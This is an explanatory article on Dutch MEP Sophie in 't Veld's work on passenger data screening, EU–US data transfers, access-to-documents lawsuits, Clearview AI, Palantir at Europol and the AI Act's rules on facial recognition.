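# Sophie in 't Veld on AI surveillance, biometrics and the EU AI Act

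## Who is Sophie in 't Veld, and what power did she have over surveillance law?

Sophie in 't Veld (born 1963) is a Dutch liberal politician who sat in the European Parliament from July 2004 to July 2024. The Parliament is directly elected and makes EU law together with the Council, which represents national governments. In 't Veld became known for her work on privacy and civil liberties. She opposed the automatic screening of airline passengers, bulk transfers of personal data to the United States, police facial recognition, spyware and the scanning of private messages. She also sued for documents that authorities wanted to keep secret. Until June 2023 she belonged to Democrats 66 (D66), a Dutch social-liberal party. She then joined Volt, a younger party that runs candidates in many EU countries and wants a federal Europe.

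### Career

In 't Veld studied history at Leiden University, worked as a translator and spent a year as a trainee policy adviser with the municipality of Gouda. In 1994 Johanna Boogerd-Quaak, who represented D66 in the European Parliament, hired her as an assistant. The European Ombudsman's curriculum vitae *Sophie (Sophia) in´t VELD, MEP* lists her next post as secretary-general of the liberal group in the Committee of the Regions, an advisory body in which local and regional politicians comment on EU legislation. She held that post from 1996 to 2004. She therefore knew the Brussels institutions well before she won her own seat in 2004, and for her first five years she was D66's only member of the European Parliament (MEP).

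Most of her later influence came from the Committee on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE), which handles legislation on policing, borders, asylum and data protection. She was its vice-chair from 2009 to 2014. Renew Europe's page *IN 'T VELD Sophia* lists her as LIBE coordinator for the liberal group, which formed in 2019. Each group has one coordinator per committee, who negotiates with the others over which group drafts which law, chooses who handles a file for the group, and works out how its members should vote. From 2018 she also chaired LIBE's rule-of-law monitoring group, which the committee set up after the murders of two investigative journalists, in Malta and Slovakia.

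In 't Veld ran for the leadership of the Renew group in 2019 and lost to Dacian Cioloș, a former Romanian prime minister. When Cioloș resigned in 2021, she stood again but withdrew, leaving the French MEP Stéphane Séjourné as the sole candidate. She could therefore shape the liberal position on a civil liberties file from inside LIBE, but others decided the group's overall line.

In the last term, she sat on committees that covered much of the surveillance agenda. The European Parliament's official record, *Sophia IN 'T VELD*, lists her on LIBE throughout and as a substitute on the special committee on artificial intelligence from September 2020 to March 2022. She then joined PEGA, the committee of inquiry into Pegasus and similar spyware, and drafted its report. She had a smaller part in the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. LIBE co-led Parliament's work on the law,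 but other members drafted and negotiated it.

Privacy campaigners regarded her as an ally, and in 2014, while in office, she joined the advisory board of Privacy International, a London-based campaign group. *Sophie in 't Veld*, a speaker profile from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), mentions two prizes for her privacy work, one from the Electronic Privacy Information Center in Washington and one from the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom.

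### The change of party and the lost seat

On 16 June 2023 in 't Veld resigned from D66 after some thirty years. *Brief aan de D66-leden* (In 't Veld, 2023), her open letter to the party's members, argued that D66 had neglected Europe. She wrote that the party had become preoccupied with national politics in The Hague, that European questions had become minor bargaining chips in domestic politics, and that no one from the European delegation had addressed a party congress since 2017. She also gave a moral reason, writing that the party had dealt inadequately with misconduct in its ranks, had failed to support the victims, and had not responded meaningfully when she repeatedly tried to raise this. The letter gives only her side and is incomplete, since she chose to leave some matters unnamed. She did not mention surveillance among her reasons.

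A year later, she told The Irish Times in *The veteran Dutch MEP running for election in Belgium* (2024) that leaving had been "a very painful decision" with several causes. She again stressed that the leadership ranked national politics and "political games" above European issues.

After the switch, she could not run in the Netherlands because Volt's Dutch branch accepted only candidates who had been members for three months beforehand, and it refused her an exemption. She still called the rule a good one because it kept out "random idiots". Volt's Belgian branch then approached her. She had lived in Belgium for thirty years, and in October 2023 the Belgian members chose her to head their list. Volt Belgium won 0.9 per cent of the vote and no seat in the June 2024 election, and her mandate ended on 15 July.

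The European Parliament's record lists in 't Veld as an independent from 16 June 2023 and as a Volt member only from 15 May 2024, two months before she left. Accounts of her last year often describe her as a Volt MEP throughout. She stayed in the Renew group for the whole period, while Damian Boeselager, Volt's German MEP, sat with the Greens. The change of party made little practical difference to her work on surveillance, because committee seats depend on the parliamentary group.

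Since then she has worked on similar subjects from outside Parliament. In October 2025 CDT Europe, which campaigns on digital rights and is the Brussels sister organisation of the Center for Democracy and Technology in Washington, introduced her as chair of its new Advisory Council (CDT Europe, 2025). That month it also advertised a session on gaps in the AI Act's remedies for people harmed by AI systems. Volt Nederland's *Eindhoven*, the notice for a talk she gave on the rule of law in May 2026, describes her as active mainly for Volt Belgium and as writing about European politics on Substack.

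### What an MEP can do about surveillance

An MEP cannot propose a law. That right belongs almost entirely to the European Commission, the EU's executive, although a quarter of the member states may also propose laws in police matters. Parliament can ask the Commission to act, but the Commission may decline if it gives reasons. In 't Veld was her group's shadow rapporteur in 2021 on LIBE's opinion about a parliamentary right to propose laws.

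Members have much more influence once a proposal exists. The responsible committee appoints a rapporteur, the MEP who drafts Parliament's version and steers it through. Every other political group names a shadow rapporteur to follow the file and negotiate compromises, and any committee member can table amendments. After votes in committee and in the full chamber, Parliament's negotiators meet the Council and the Commission in closed talks known as trilogues and bring back a single text for a final vote. In 't Veld was a shadow rapporteur on the ePrivacy Regulation, a 2017 proposal on the confidentiality of electronic communications. Parliament and the Council never reached agreement, and in February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal.

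A rapporteur who wants a law to pass has to accept much of what the governments want in it. As rapporteur, in 't Veld negotiated the standards for reception facilities in the EU's 2024 migration pact, a package of ten linked laws. She told The Irish Times that if she had followed her heart and her conscience, she would have voted against the whole package. She thought it was "ugly", but also perhaps the last real chance of reform for years.

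Parliament has less room to bargain over international agreements, because it can only accept or reject the text. Since the Lisbon Treaty took effect in December 2009, the EU has needed Parliament's consent for most agreements with other countries, including those under which police and security agencies receive personal data. Parliament can also ask the EU's Court of Justice beforehand whether a draft agreement is compatible with the treaties. During in 't Veld's first five years in Parliament, its power over such agreements was much weaker, and on police cooperation governments only had to consult it before deciding. In her early campaigns she could therefore use publicity and persuasion, but she often had no binding vote.

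A single MEP can also put written questions to the Commission and the Council. The institution must then state its position in writing, though the answer may lack substance. Only a committee, a political group or at least 5% of MEPs can table an oral question with a debate.

A committee of inquiry has more weight. A quarter of all MEPs can request one to examine alleged breaches of EU law or failures in applying it. The committee invites witnesses, travels, commissions studies and publishes findings, but it has no power of subpoena. Governments should in principle send an official when asked, but the 1995 rules on inquiries let them refuse on grounds of secrecy or national security, and the committee cannot fine anyone for staying away. Its recommendations do not bind the Commission. Amnesty International's *Joint Statement* (2026), published some three years after PEGA finished its work,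 still called on the Commission to respond publicly to the committee's recommendations. It was signed by a coalition of campaign groups, including CDT Europe, and by individual experts, but In 't Veld was not listed among them.

An MEP can go to court on roughly the same terms as anyone else. Every EU citizen may request documents from the institutions and challenge a refusal before the EU's General Court, as in 't Veld did. Challenging a law itself is much harder. Parliament as an institution can ask the Court of Justice to annul one, but an individual must normally show that the law concerns her directly and individually, which few people can do when it covers the entire population.

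### The legal tests

Arguments about surveillance in the EU start from two articles of the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which became binding in December 2009. Article 7 gives everyone a right to respect for their private and family life, home and communications. Article 8 adds a separate right to the protection of personal data, which can cover a list of flight bookings even if the list contains nothing intimate. Whoever handles personal data must do so fairly, for specified purposes, and with the person's consent or another legitimate basis in law. People may see the data that others hold about them and have errors corrected, and an independent authority must supervise compliance.

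Neither right is absolute. Article 52 of the Charter sets the conditions for limiting them. Any limit must have a basis in law and leave the essence of the right intact. It must serve an aim of general interest, such as fighting crime, or protect the rights of others. It must also be necessary and proportionate, which means that it can achieve the aim, that no milder measure would work as well, and that the harm to people's rights does not outweigh the benefit.

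The Court of Justice applied this test in April 2014 in *Digital Rights Ireland*, a case about a 2006 EU directive that required telecoms companies to store everyone's call and location data for six months to two years. The judges found a particularly serious interference with both rights, but accepted that the essence of the rights survived because the companies did not store what people said to each other. They also accepted the aim of fighting serious crime and agreed that the data could help investigators. However, they found that the directive went further than necessary and struck down all of it. It covered people with no link to any crime, set no objective limits on police access and required no prior check by a court or independent body.

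Most disputes in this field are about that difference between useful and necessary. Police forces can nearly always point to cases in which stored data helped. They also argue, with some force, that nobody can know in advance whose data an investigation will need, so a narrower measure would miss the people it is meant to catch. Critics reply that this reasoning would justify storing anything about anyone. The Court has mostly agreed with the critics, though it has since allowed general retention of such data for a limited period, subject to independent review, when a state faces a genuine and serious threat to its national security.

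Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State." The Charter binds national governments only when they are implementing EU law, so it does not apply to activities that this rule places outside EU law. National constitutions and the European Convention on Human Rights still apply. The scope of the exemption is disputed. In October 2020, in a case that Privacy International had brought against the British government, the Court held that governments cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security. EU law applies when a state orders telecoms companies to hand data to its intelligence services, but is far less likely to apply when an intelligence service collects the data itself without imposing any duty on a company.

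Governments defend the exemption by arguing that intelligence work depends on secrecy and that they alone answer to their voters for keeping the country safe. Many MEPs think governments abuse it. In *Two years after PEGA*, Hannah Neumann, a German Green, accused member states of using national security as a pretext to block action on spyware. Her charge was political, but the government whose conduct is in question is usually also the one that invokes the exemption.

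More broadly, In 't Veld argued that the EU's governments answer to nobody at European level. She mainly criticised the European Council, where national leaders meet regularly to set the Union's political direction. In April 2022 she called it "from a democratic point of view, a monster", according to Dutch News's *Dutch MEP slams 'dysfunctional European Council', urges EU reform* (2022). She returned to the subject in *Naakte Macht* (Naked Power), a 2023 pamphlet on the gap between European power and European democracy. According to Volt Belgium's *Sophie in 't Veld*, she wants a Parliament assertive enough to counter the heads of government, and wants their council brought under democratic control.

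## Why did she fight passenger profiling, data transfers to the United States and official secrecy?

In 't Veld's longest campaign concerned passenger name records (PNR), the data that airlines hold on every booking. Governments wanted to search these records for terrorists and smugglers. She objected that they were screening millions of people whom nobody suspected of anything, and that their deals with the United States gave away rights that EU law guarantees. She also thought they hid too much of how they reached those deals, and she went to court in Washington and Luxembourg over secrecy.

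### How states screen passengers

A booking record contains the passenger's name, contact details, itinerary, payment method, seat, baggage and travel agency. Each item reveals little by itself, but the Court of Justice of the European Union (2022) observed that together they can expose a person's relationships, finances, diet or state of health.

Under the EU's 2016 PNR Directive, airlines send the passenger records of every flight into or out of the Union to a Passenger Information Unit. Each member state runs its own unit. The data arrive one to two days before departure, so the police have time to prepare an arrest.

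The unit's software then compares each record with databases of wanted people and objects, and tests it against risk criteria that officials have set in advance from past cases. In its review of the directive, the European Commission (2020) gave examples of such criteria: a ticket from an agency that traffickers are known to use, a route longer and more expensive than a tourist would choose, or luggage that does not fit the length of the stay. The criteria are meant to find people the police do not already know about, whom the database check cannot find.

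When the software flags a passenger, an official examines the record and either drops it or passes it to the police or another authority. That authority may not rely on the software's result alone to make a decision that seriously affects someone. The unit masks names and contact details after six months, and the directive as written requires it to keep the records for five years.

Most of the software's alarms are false. According to a Commission review, it flagged 0.59% of passengers in 2019, and officials passed on 0.11%. Out of a million passengers, that makes 5,900 flagged and 1,100 passed on, so officials dropped about 81% of those flagged. The rates for 2018 were lower, at 0.25% and 0.04%, but officials dropped a larger share, 84%. The Court, relying on the same review, put the false alarms in both years at "at least five out of six", which is slightly too high for 2019. The percentages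 count referrals, not arrests or convictions, so they don't show how many of the passengers passed on had committed a crime.

The Commission took these small percentages as evidence that the system was well targeted. The European Data Protection Board (2021), which brings together the national privacy regulators, applied them to 924 million passengers a year and estimated that 5.45 million people were flagged, of whom 4.44 million were cleared by hand and 1.02 million were passed on. The total is rough because it may include flights whose records no state collected, and it counts frequent flyers many times. The Board also explained that many matches fail because booking records often lack a date of birth, so officials cannot tell a traveller from a wanted person of the same name.

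The police can point to successes. In one of the Commission's cases, the criteria picked out a previously unknown passenger who was carrying 4 kg of heroin. In another, a database match led to the arrest of a suspect in the kidnapping and attempted murder of a 17-year-old. The Data Protection Board replied that thirteen case studies, described in little detail, could not justify processing on this scale. It added that border guards would have caught one of the fugitives anyway in an ordinary passport check.

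### The agreements with Australia, the United States and Canada

The United States began to demand these records from European airlines after the attacks of September 2001, long before the EU had its own system. A 2007 agreement provisionally covered the transfers. After the Lisbon Treaty gave Parliament a veto, in 't Veld became its rapporteur on the PNR agreements. In May 2010 Parliament postponed its vote on the existing deals and asked the Commission to negotiate better ones.

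She did not reject every such agreement. On her recommendation Parliament approved a new one with Australia in October 2011, under which the Australian authorities keep the data for five and a half years.

The agreement with the United States allowed the Department of Homeland Security to hold passenger data in an active database for five years, masking names after six months, as DW reported in *EU passes US data-sharing deal* (2012). The records then moved to a dormant database, where officials could restore the names for up to ten more years in terrorism cases and five in cases of other serious crime. The agreement also allowed officials to use the data to select travellers for closer questioning at the border.

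In 't Veld advised Parliament to refuse consent to the deal, but the LIBE committee overruled her in March 2012, and its report, which still carried her name, recommended consent. According to a note by the Council of the European Union (2012), in the debate before the final vote she objected to using the data for anything beyond fighting crime and terrorism, said that fundamental rights and EU law were not negotiable, and warned that other countries would treat the deal as a precedent.

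On 19 April 2012 Parliament approved the agreement by 409 votes to 226, with 33 abstentions. It also rejected a proposal to ask the Court of Justice for an opinion first. In 't Veld withdrew her name from the report. In *Europe approves passenger data deal with the US*, Travel Weekly quoted her as saying that nine years of negotiation had produced only "reluctant support from a divided House". About two-thirds of the members of her own liberal group who took part voted against the agreement, according to Lib Dem Voice's *European Parliament votes through new agreement on transfer of air passenger data*.

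The majority argued, reasonably, that the text was a clear enough improvement on the 2007 deal, as Casert reported in *EU Parliament backs US passenger data deal* (2012). Cecilia Malmström, the commissioner for home affairs, said in a statement carried by PR Newswire, *European Parliament Approves Passenger Name Record Agreement with the United States* (2012), that the new agreement protected privacy better, gave airlines legal certainty and met American security needs. Rejecting it would at best have left the weaker 2007 rules in place. In 't Veld said that Washington had also put pressure on members by making clear that a no vote would end visa-free travel for Europeans, which many of her colleagues understandably did not want.

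In November 2014, with in 't Veld again as rapporteur, Parliament voted by 383 to 271 to ask the Court whether a new PNR agreement with Canada was compatible with the treaties and the Charter. The critics had failed to win such a referral in 2012.

### What the judges accepted

In Opinion 1/15, issued in July 2017, the Court answered that the EU could not conclude the Canadian agreement as it stood. It was the first time the Court had assessed a draft international agreement against the Charter. The judges accepted that Canada could receive data on all passengers and screen them before arrival. They objected to vague categories of data, to the transfer of sensitive information such as religion or health, and to the use of travellers' records after they had entered the country without prior independent review. They also held that Canada could not keep all travellers' data after they left on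 the chance that some might prove useful.

The Data Protection Board wanted the Commission to bring the American and Australian agreements into line with the Court's opinion on the Canadian agreement. The Court did not examine the American agreement because Parliament had declined to ask it to, but that agreement keeps every traveller's record for years after the visit, which is hard to reconcile with the Court's reasoning on Canada.

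The EU's own system came before the Court of Justice after the Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, challenged Belgium's PNR law. In June 2022, in case C-817/19, the Court called the directive a "continuous, untargeted and systematic" surveillance regime, but upheld it by reading strict limits into the text.

The ruling lets states use the records only against terrorism and serious crime with at least an indirect link to air travel. Units may match them only with databases of people and objects that the authorities are looking for or have put under alert, which rules out broad searches of intelligence files. A state may screen all flights within the EU only while it faces a genuine terrorist threat, for a limited time and under independent review. Without such a threat, it must choose particular routes or airports and give reasons. The ruling also bars states from keeping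 every passenger's data for five years regardless of risk, according to the summary in the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU Case C-817/19*.

The Court also barred self-learning artificial intelligence from the screening. The directive requires "pre-determined" criteria, and the judges held that this excludes systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. They also reasoned that if nobody can tell why a program flagged a passenger, the official reviewing the alarm has nothing to check, and the passenger cannot show a court that the result was discriminatory. The Court did not decide whether a unit may use machine learning to suggest criteria that officials then examine and set. The ban on systems that change their own criteria would not cover that practice, but the objection about opacity might still apply.

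In 't Veld was therefore largely right about purpose and safeguards, and that an international agreement cannot override fundamental rights. She lost on the larger question of whether states may screen everyone who flies into or out of the EU. The judges accepted such screening because a system that exempted some groups would miss unknown suspects and be easy to evade. They also accepted preset risk profiles, provided that the criteria do not discriminate and that a person reviews each alarm. The digital rights network EDRi regretted in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* (2022) that the court had not struck down the directive.

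### Her lawsuits

In 't Veld's first case began with the extra security checks she faced on visits to the United States. In 2008 she sued the Department of Homeland Security to see what information it had collected on her, represented by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group. She had to rely on the Freedom of Information Act, which anyone can use, because the US Privacy Act then gave rights over personal files only to American citizens and permanent residents. By January 2009 a judge in Washington had ruled that the government did not need to explain why it kept singling her out. The case gave European travellers no new rights, but it illustrated her complaint about the PNR agreements, which was that Europeans had little means of finding out what American agencies did with their data.

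The second case was about bank transfers. After the 2001 attacks, the US Treasury obtained payment records from SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries messages between banks, to trace terrorist money. In 2009 the EU prepared to negotiate an agreement on this access, and the Council's Legal Service wrote an opinion on the agreement's legal basis, the treaty article that would authorise the EU to conclude it. The choice of article was politically sensitive because it affected how much say Parliament would have.

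In 't Veld requested the opinion on 28 July 2009. The Council refused at first, then in October released the introduction, four paragraphs and one sentence of a fifth. She sued on 31 December 2009, so accounts that date her first victory to that month are wrong. On 4 May 2012, the General Court of the European Union (2012) ruled in case T-529/09 that the Council could withhold passages on the content of the agreement and the EU's negotiating aims, but could not withhold the analysis of the legal basis merely because the institutions disagreed about it.

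The Council appealed with the Commission's support, while Parliament backed In 't Veld. The Council argued that the Americans could exploit any doubt about the EU's powers, and that its lawyers would stop giving frank written advice if outsiders could read it. In 't Veld answered that the legal basis was an internal matter and that a negotiating partner also wants a lawful agreement. She also pointed out that she had already read the opinion as an MEP and was suing over the public's right to read it.

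On 3 July 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union dismissed the Council's appeal in *Council v In 't Veld* (C-350/12 P). It held that an institution refusing access must explain how disclosure would specifically and actually harm a protected interest, and that the harm must be reasonably foreseeable. A sensitive subject is not reason enough to refuse, and the same rules apply when the institution is negotiating a treaty rather than making law. The General Court had also found an overriding public interest in disclosure, partly because the agreement touched on data protection, but the Court of Justice did not decide that point.

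Peers (2014), who writes on EU law, thought the judgment significantly widened public access to legal advice. According to the campaign group Access Info (2014), the Council's own secretariat agreed that it left less room to refuse access. Agence Europe reported in *Sophie in 't Veld wins her case against Council over SWIFT* that the Council had to re-examine her request. But the judgment came late for in 't Veld's purposes, nearly five years after she made the request. By then Parliament had already rejected an interim SWIFT agreement, in February 2010, and approved a revised one that July.

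She did much worse in the third case, T-301/10. In 't Veld had asked the Commission for its documents on the negotiation of the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA), a treaty between the EU, the United States, Japan and others on enforcing intellectual property rights, including online. The Commission released some in full and others with passages blacked out, and withheld the rest. In March 2013 the General Court largely sided with the Commission, annulling only its refusal to release one document and a few of the deletions. The judges held that publishing negotiating positions could damage trust between the parties, and that the public's role in treaty negotiations is necessarily limited. Parliament had already rejected ACTA in July 2012.

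The two Luxembourg rulings help show which official documents on technology law people can expect to obtain. If the EU negotiated a treaty on artificial intelligence, for example, citizens would have a strong claim to the legal advice on whether it had the power to sign, but a weak one to its negotiating instructions. The standard of openness is higher still for ordinary legislation. In 2018 the General Court held, in a case brought by the transparency campaigner Emilio De Capitani, that Parliament could not keep the working tables from trilogues secret as a general rule. But an institution can still refuse access and force the applicant to sue, and the law has often passed by the time the judges rule.

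### Commercial data and the Schrems rulings

Companies also send personal data across the Atlantic when a European uses an American social network or an employer stores its files with an American cloud provider. EU law lets companies transfer this data freely only if the Commission has decided that the receiving country protects it adequately. The Court interprets "adequately" to mean that the protection must be essentially equivalent to the EU's.

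The Commission issued its first such decision for American companies in 2000. Under this scheme, Safe Harbour, companies promised to follow privacy principles. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor of the US National Security Agency, revealed how extensively American intelligence could reach data held by those companies. In 't Veld was the liberal shadow rapporteur on LIBE's inquiry into the revelations. The resulting resolution, in March 2014, called for the immediate suspension of Safe Harbour. The Commission preferred to repair the scheme. It had sent Washington thirteen recommendations and argued that an abrupt end would hurt European businesses.

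The Court ended the scheme in October 2015. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, had complained about Facebook's transfers, and the judges found that the Commission had never properly established that American law offered adequate protection. The replacement, Privacy Shield, came with an ombudsperson for complaints about surveillance and written assurances from the US government. In 't Veld objected early in 2016 that the assurances were political commitments and not law, so a new US administration could undo them. The Commission defended them as binding limits that it would review every year. The Court struck down Privacy Shield too in July 2020, in a second case that grew out of Schrems's complaint. It found that US surveillance programmes went beyond what was strictly necessary and that the ombudsperson could not bind the intelligence services.

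The Commission adopted the current scheme, the Data Privacy Framework, in July 2023. It relies on an executive order by President Biden that limits intelligence gathering to what is necessary and proportionate and lets Europeans take complaints to a new Data Protection Review Court. The Commission argued that the court fixed the defects of the ombudsperson because it can issue binding orders. Parliament was not convinced, and in May 2023 it had urged the Commission not to adopt the decision, in a resolution prepared by Juan Fernando López Aguilar, the Spanish socialist who chaired LIBE. In 't Veld was not the leading voice on this file, but her 2016 objection also applies to the new scheme, because a president can revoke an executive order without asking Congress.

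Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, challenged the Framework, but the General Court dismissed his case in September 2025. It held that the review court was sufficiently independent and that judicial review after the fact was enough for bulk collection of data. The judges assessed American law as it stood in July 2023. They therefore did not consider later events, such as President Trump's removal in January 2025 of the Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which helps to supervise the safeguards. Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice at the end of October 2025. At the start of 2026 the appeal was pending and the Framework remained in force.

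## What did she say and do about facial recognition and the AI Act?

On 18 January 2020 The New York Times reported that more than 600 law enforcement agencies around the world used Clearview AI, an American facial recognition app. In 't Veld and several other Renew MEPs then wrote to the European Commission and the European Data Protection Board to ask whether European police were among the users. In 2023 she voted in committee for a version of the AI Act that was stricter on facial recognition than the final law.

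### Clearview AI

Clearview built its database by scraping, using software to copy pictures in bulk from social media and other websites. By early 2020 it had more than three billion pictures. When a police officer uploads a photo of an unknown person, the app converts the face into a biometric template, a numerical description that a computer can compare with others. It then returns links to matching public pictures, and the linked pages may show who the person is. A police force's own database mostly covers people who have already come to its attention, but Clearview's can include anyone who has ever appeared in a photo online.

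According to Renew Europe, the MEPs asked whether any police or intelligence agency in the EU used Clearview, and whether the company held images of people in the EU. They also asked whether such use complied with EU privacy law and with the EU's agreements with the United States on police cooperation, and whether the Commission and the Board would issue a recommendation on Clearview and similar apps. The group's website dates its press release to February 2021, which must be wrong, because the Board answered in June 2020.

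In 't Veld said in the release that she wanted to "wholeheartedly embrace new technologies" while monitoring their effect on people. She welcomed the "reflection pause" on facial recognition that the Commission was then considering. A leaked draft of the Commission's AI policy paper had raised the idea of a temporary ban in public places, but the Commission dropped it from the version it published that February. She asked for careful scrutiny and urgent guidance, but did not call for a permanent ban. Her German colleague Moritz Körner said more bluntly that Europe had to prevent its police from using the technology indiscriminately.

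The European Data Protection Board (2020) replied on 10 June to eight MEPs, listing in 't Veld first. It explained that police may, under strict conditions, compare a photo with an official database established by law. It said using Clearview would be "fundamentally different", because officers would send personal data to a private company outside the EU and match it against a huge and arbitrary collection of faces. The Board doubted that any European or national law permitted this. It also thought that a database filled without limit or any link to a particular crime would probably fail the strict necessity test. It concluded that police use of the app would "likely not be consistent" with EU data protection law.

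The Board could answer the MEPs' first question only by pointing to media reports and to one member state where police had admitted limited use. It called its assessment preliminary and left enforcement to the national regulators. It said little about intelligence services, because EU law only partly covers national security.

Sweden's regulator soon confirmed that police there had used Clearview's app, according to Biometric Update's *EU regulators warns facial recognition in law enforcement*. Finland's data protection ombudsman reprimanded the National Bureau of Investigation, whose child exploitation unit had used the app for a month. Finnish officers had learned of it in 2019 at a meeting hosted by Europol, the EU's police agency, according to Biometric Update's *Proposed facial recognition ban in EU doesn’t go far enough*.

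Regulators also acted against Clearview AI. Privacy International and its partners filed complaints in five countries in 2021, and all five authorities found Clearview's practices unlawful, according to the group's page *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe*. The French authority later imposed a further penalty because Clearview had not obeyed its order. In 2024 the Dutch authority fined the company €30.5 million, threatened more than €5 million in further penalties, and said it wanted to hold the company's management personally liable. Clearview's chief legal officer called the decision "unlawful" and "unenforceable", arguing that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) did not apply to the company, according to Biometric Update's *Dutch data regulator fines Clearview AI €30M, wants personal liability for CEO*.

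He may be right about the money, even if he is wrong about the law. The Greek investigative outlet Solomon (2025) found that Clearview appeared to be still operating despite the fines and bans. Experts told it that European regulators had succeeded against Google, Amazon and Meta because those companies have an established presence in the EU. The regulators can therefore stop a European police force from using Clearview, but they have not stopped Clearview from collecting images of Europeans' faces.

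### Palantir and Europol

In October 2020 in 't Veld criticised another American supplier, Palantir, in an article for about:intel, an online forum on intelligence and surveillance policy. Palantir sells data analysis software to governments and companies. She wrote that technology companies are never neutral, and that Palantir worked for the CIA, the National Security Agency and the American immigration authorities. She argued that European bodies should not help foreign security services watch Europeans.

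Much of her evidence concerned Europol, which used Palantir's program Gotham. The Commission had described this use in reply to a parliamentary question. *Europol uses Palantir* (2020) summarised the answer but did not name the MEP who had asked, so it is unclear whether the question was in 't Veld's. Europol tested Gotham in 2016, in a task force formed after the terrorist attacks in France, and had used it continuously since mid-2017. The program links structured data, such as contact lists, travel histories and tables of phones near a mobile mast, with material such as photos. It then draws the connections between people, objects and events, which investigators hope will give them new leads. The files covered suspects, their contacts, and businesses such as travel agencies.

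In 't Veld also objected to Palantir's access to officials. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had met the company's chief executive in Davos, and nobody had kept notes. A senior Europol analyst had spent a year and a half at Palantir and then returned to Europol as a data protection specialist. In 't Veld concluded that companies outside the EU's jurisdiction should have no part in domestic security, especially if they have close ties to American intelligence.

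Her article made a good case about secrecy and dependence, but it gave no evidence that Palantir had passed Europol's data to Washington. She also traced Europol's indirect relationship with Palantir back to 2012, when Europol's contract with the consultancy Capgemini began. The Commission did not say whether Europol used Palantir's software before the 2016 test. It said that special staff processed the data in a "separated, highly protected operational environment". Even with a European supplier, Europol could still share its findings with American authorities under its own agreement.

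Newman (2020) reported in *Europol's use of Palantir software sparks queries from EU data agency* that the EU's data protection supervisor, who oversees how EU bodies handle personal data, was also asking Europol about the software by June 2020. In 't Veld's argument about dependence has since become common among governments. In June 2026 the Dutch state secretary for defence, Derk Boswijk, told parliament that a "fully fledged alternative" to Palantir had to be available within two years, according to Euronews (2026). He described Dutch use since 2010 as very limited and compartmentalised. His timetable also suggests that police and defence ministries kept buying from the company because they still had no full replacement.

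### How Parliament came to back a ban

The AI Act dispute was about remote biometric identification (RBI), which identifies people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. "Real-time" RBI uses live camera images and "post" RBI uses recordings. In April 2021 the Commission proposed to ban police from using real-time RBI in public places, except to find victims, prevent attacks and trace suspects in a long list of crimes.

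Parliament wanted to go further, and in October 2021 it passed a non-binding resolution on AI in criminal law by 377 votes to 248, with 62 abstentions. The resolution called for a ban on biometric processing that leads to mass surveillance in public places. It also called for an end to police use of private face databases, naming Clearview and citing the Board's opinion of June 2020. In 't Veld's letter had thus helped give Parliament an argument.

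Renew had the deciding votes, because the Socialists, the Greens and the Left largely favoured a ban and the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) wanted exceptions. The liberal group was itself divided and did not back a full ban until 2022. Some members never accepted it. Andrus Ansip, a former Estonian prime minister, argued that the law should restrict particular uses instead of forbidding a whole technology, and that nobody in Europe would develop a system they could not use. He would have allowed live recognition for especially serious crimes, with a court's permission.

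In 't Veld voted for the AI Act text that the two lead committees adopted on 11 May 2023. The European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2023) records 83 members in favour, 7 against and 12 abstaining. In her group, Renew, 14 members voted for the text and three abstained, including Ansip. This vote is the clearest evidence of where she stood on the AI Act. It shows that she accepted a ban on live facial recognition in public, but it doesn't show how much the ban mattered to her, because members were voting on the entire text. Four members of the far-right Identity and Democracy group also voted for the text.

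The EPP then tried to restore the exceptions in the full chamber. On 14 June 2023, members rejected its amendment and upheld the ban by 335 votes to 235, according to Euronews (2023). They went on to adopt Parliament's whole position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. In 't Veld did not speak in the debate the day before or submit a written statement. Parliament also voted that week on the spyware recommendations she had drafted.

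Parliament's negotiators gave up the complete ban in the December 2023 trilogues, after the governments had insisted on exceptions for their police. In return, Parliament kept several other prohibitions, including one on emotion recognition at work and in schools.

On 13 March 2024 Parliament approved the result by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. HowTheyVote.eu's *Artificial Intelligence Act* counts 80 Renew members in favour, 2 against, 7 abstaining and 13 absent or not voting. One of the two opponents was Abir Al-Sahlani of Sweden, who had supported the stricter committee text alongside in 't Veld. These totals do not show how in 't Veld voted, and the group's line is not enough to infer it. It is also unclear whether she signed any of the roughly 3,300 amendments that members tabled to the original proposal.

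By then, her own legislative work was on other subjects. The European Parliament's *Verbatim report of proceedings* (2024) shows that on 12 March 2024, the day members debated the final AI Act, they also voted on her report on criminal penalties for breaking EU sanctions.

### The case for exceptions

Jeroen Lenaers, a Dutch Christian Democrat, put the EPP's case in the June 2023 debate (European Parliament, *Législation sur l’intelligence artificielle (débat)*, 2023). He agreed that citizens needed protection from AI, but said that the police also needed AI to protect them. He said that 76% of the abducted children who die do so within three hours of disappearing. His group therefore wanted to allow live recognition in narrow circumstances: to find missing children, prevent terrorist attacks and catch serious criminals.

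This argument is hard to dismiss, because a system that spots a child's face at a railway station could save a life. But the figure covers only children who are killed. It shows that time is short, not that facial recognition would find them in time, and Lenaers offered no case in which it had.

Brando Benifei, the Italian socialist who steered the law with Renew's Dragoş Tudorache, said live recognition had no proven benefit for public safety, but that its errors were well established, particularly with women, children and people who are not white. He pointed out that Parliament's text still let police search recordings to investigate a crime already committed, if a judge agreed. Police could use this for an abduction, though it might be too slow, but not to find a child who has wandered off.

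Karen Melchior, a Danish liberal, thought the police already had effective tools. Petar Vitanov, a Bulgarian socialist, predicted that criminals would learn to evade the cameras and innocent people would suffer. He told a story about soldiers who got past a Pentagon detection system by somersaulting, hiding in cardboard boxes and dressing up as a tree. The comparison is weak because that system was built to detect human beings, not particular faces, though a mask can defeat facial recognition too.

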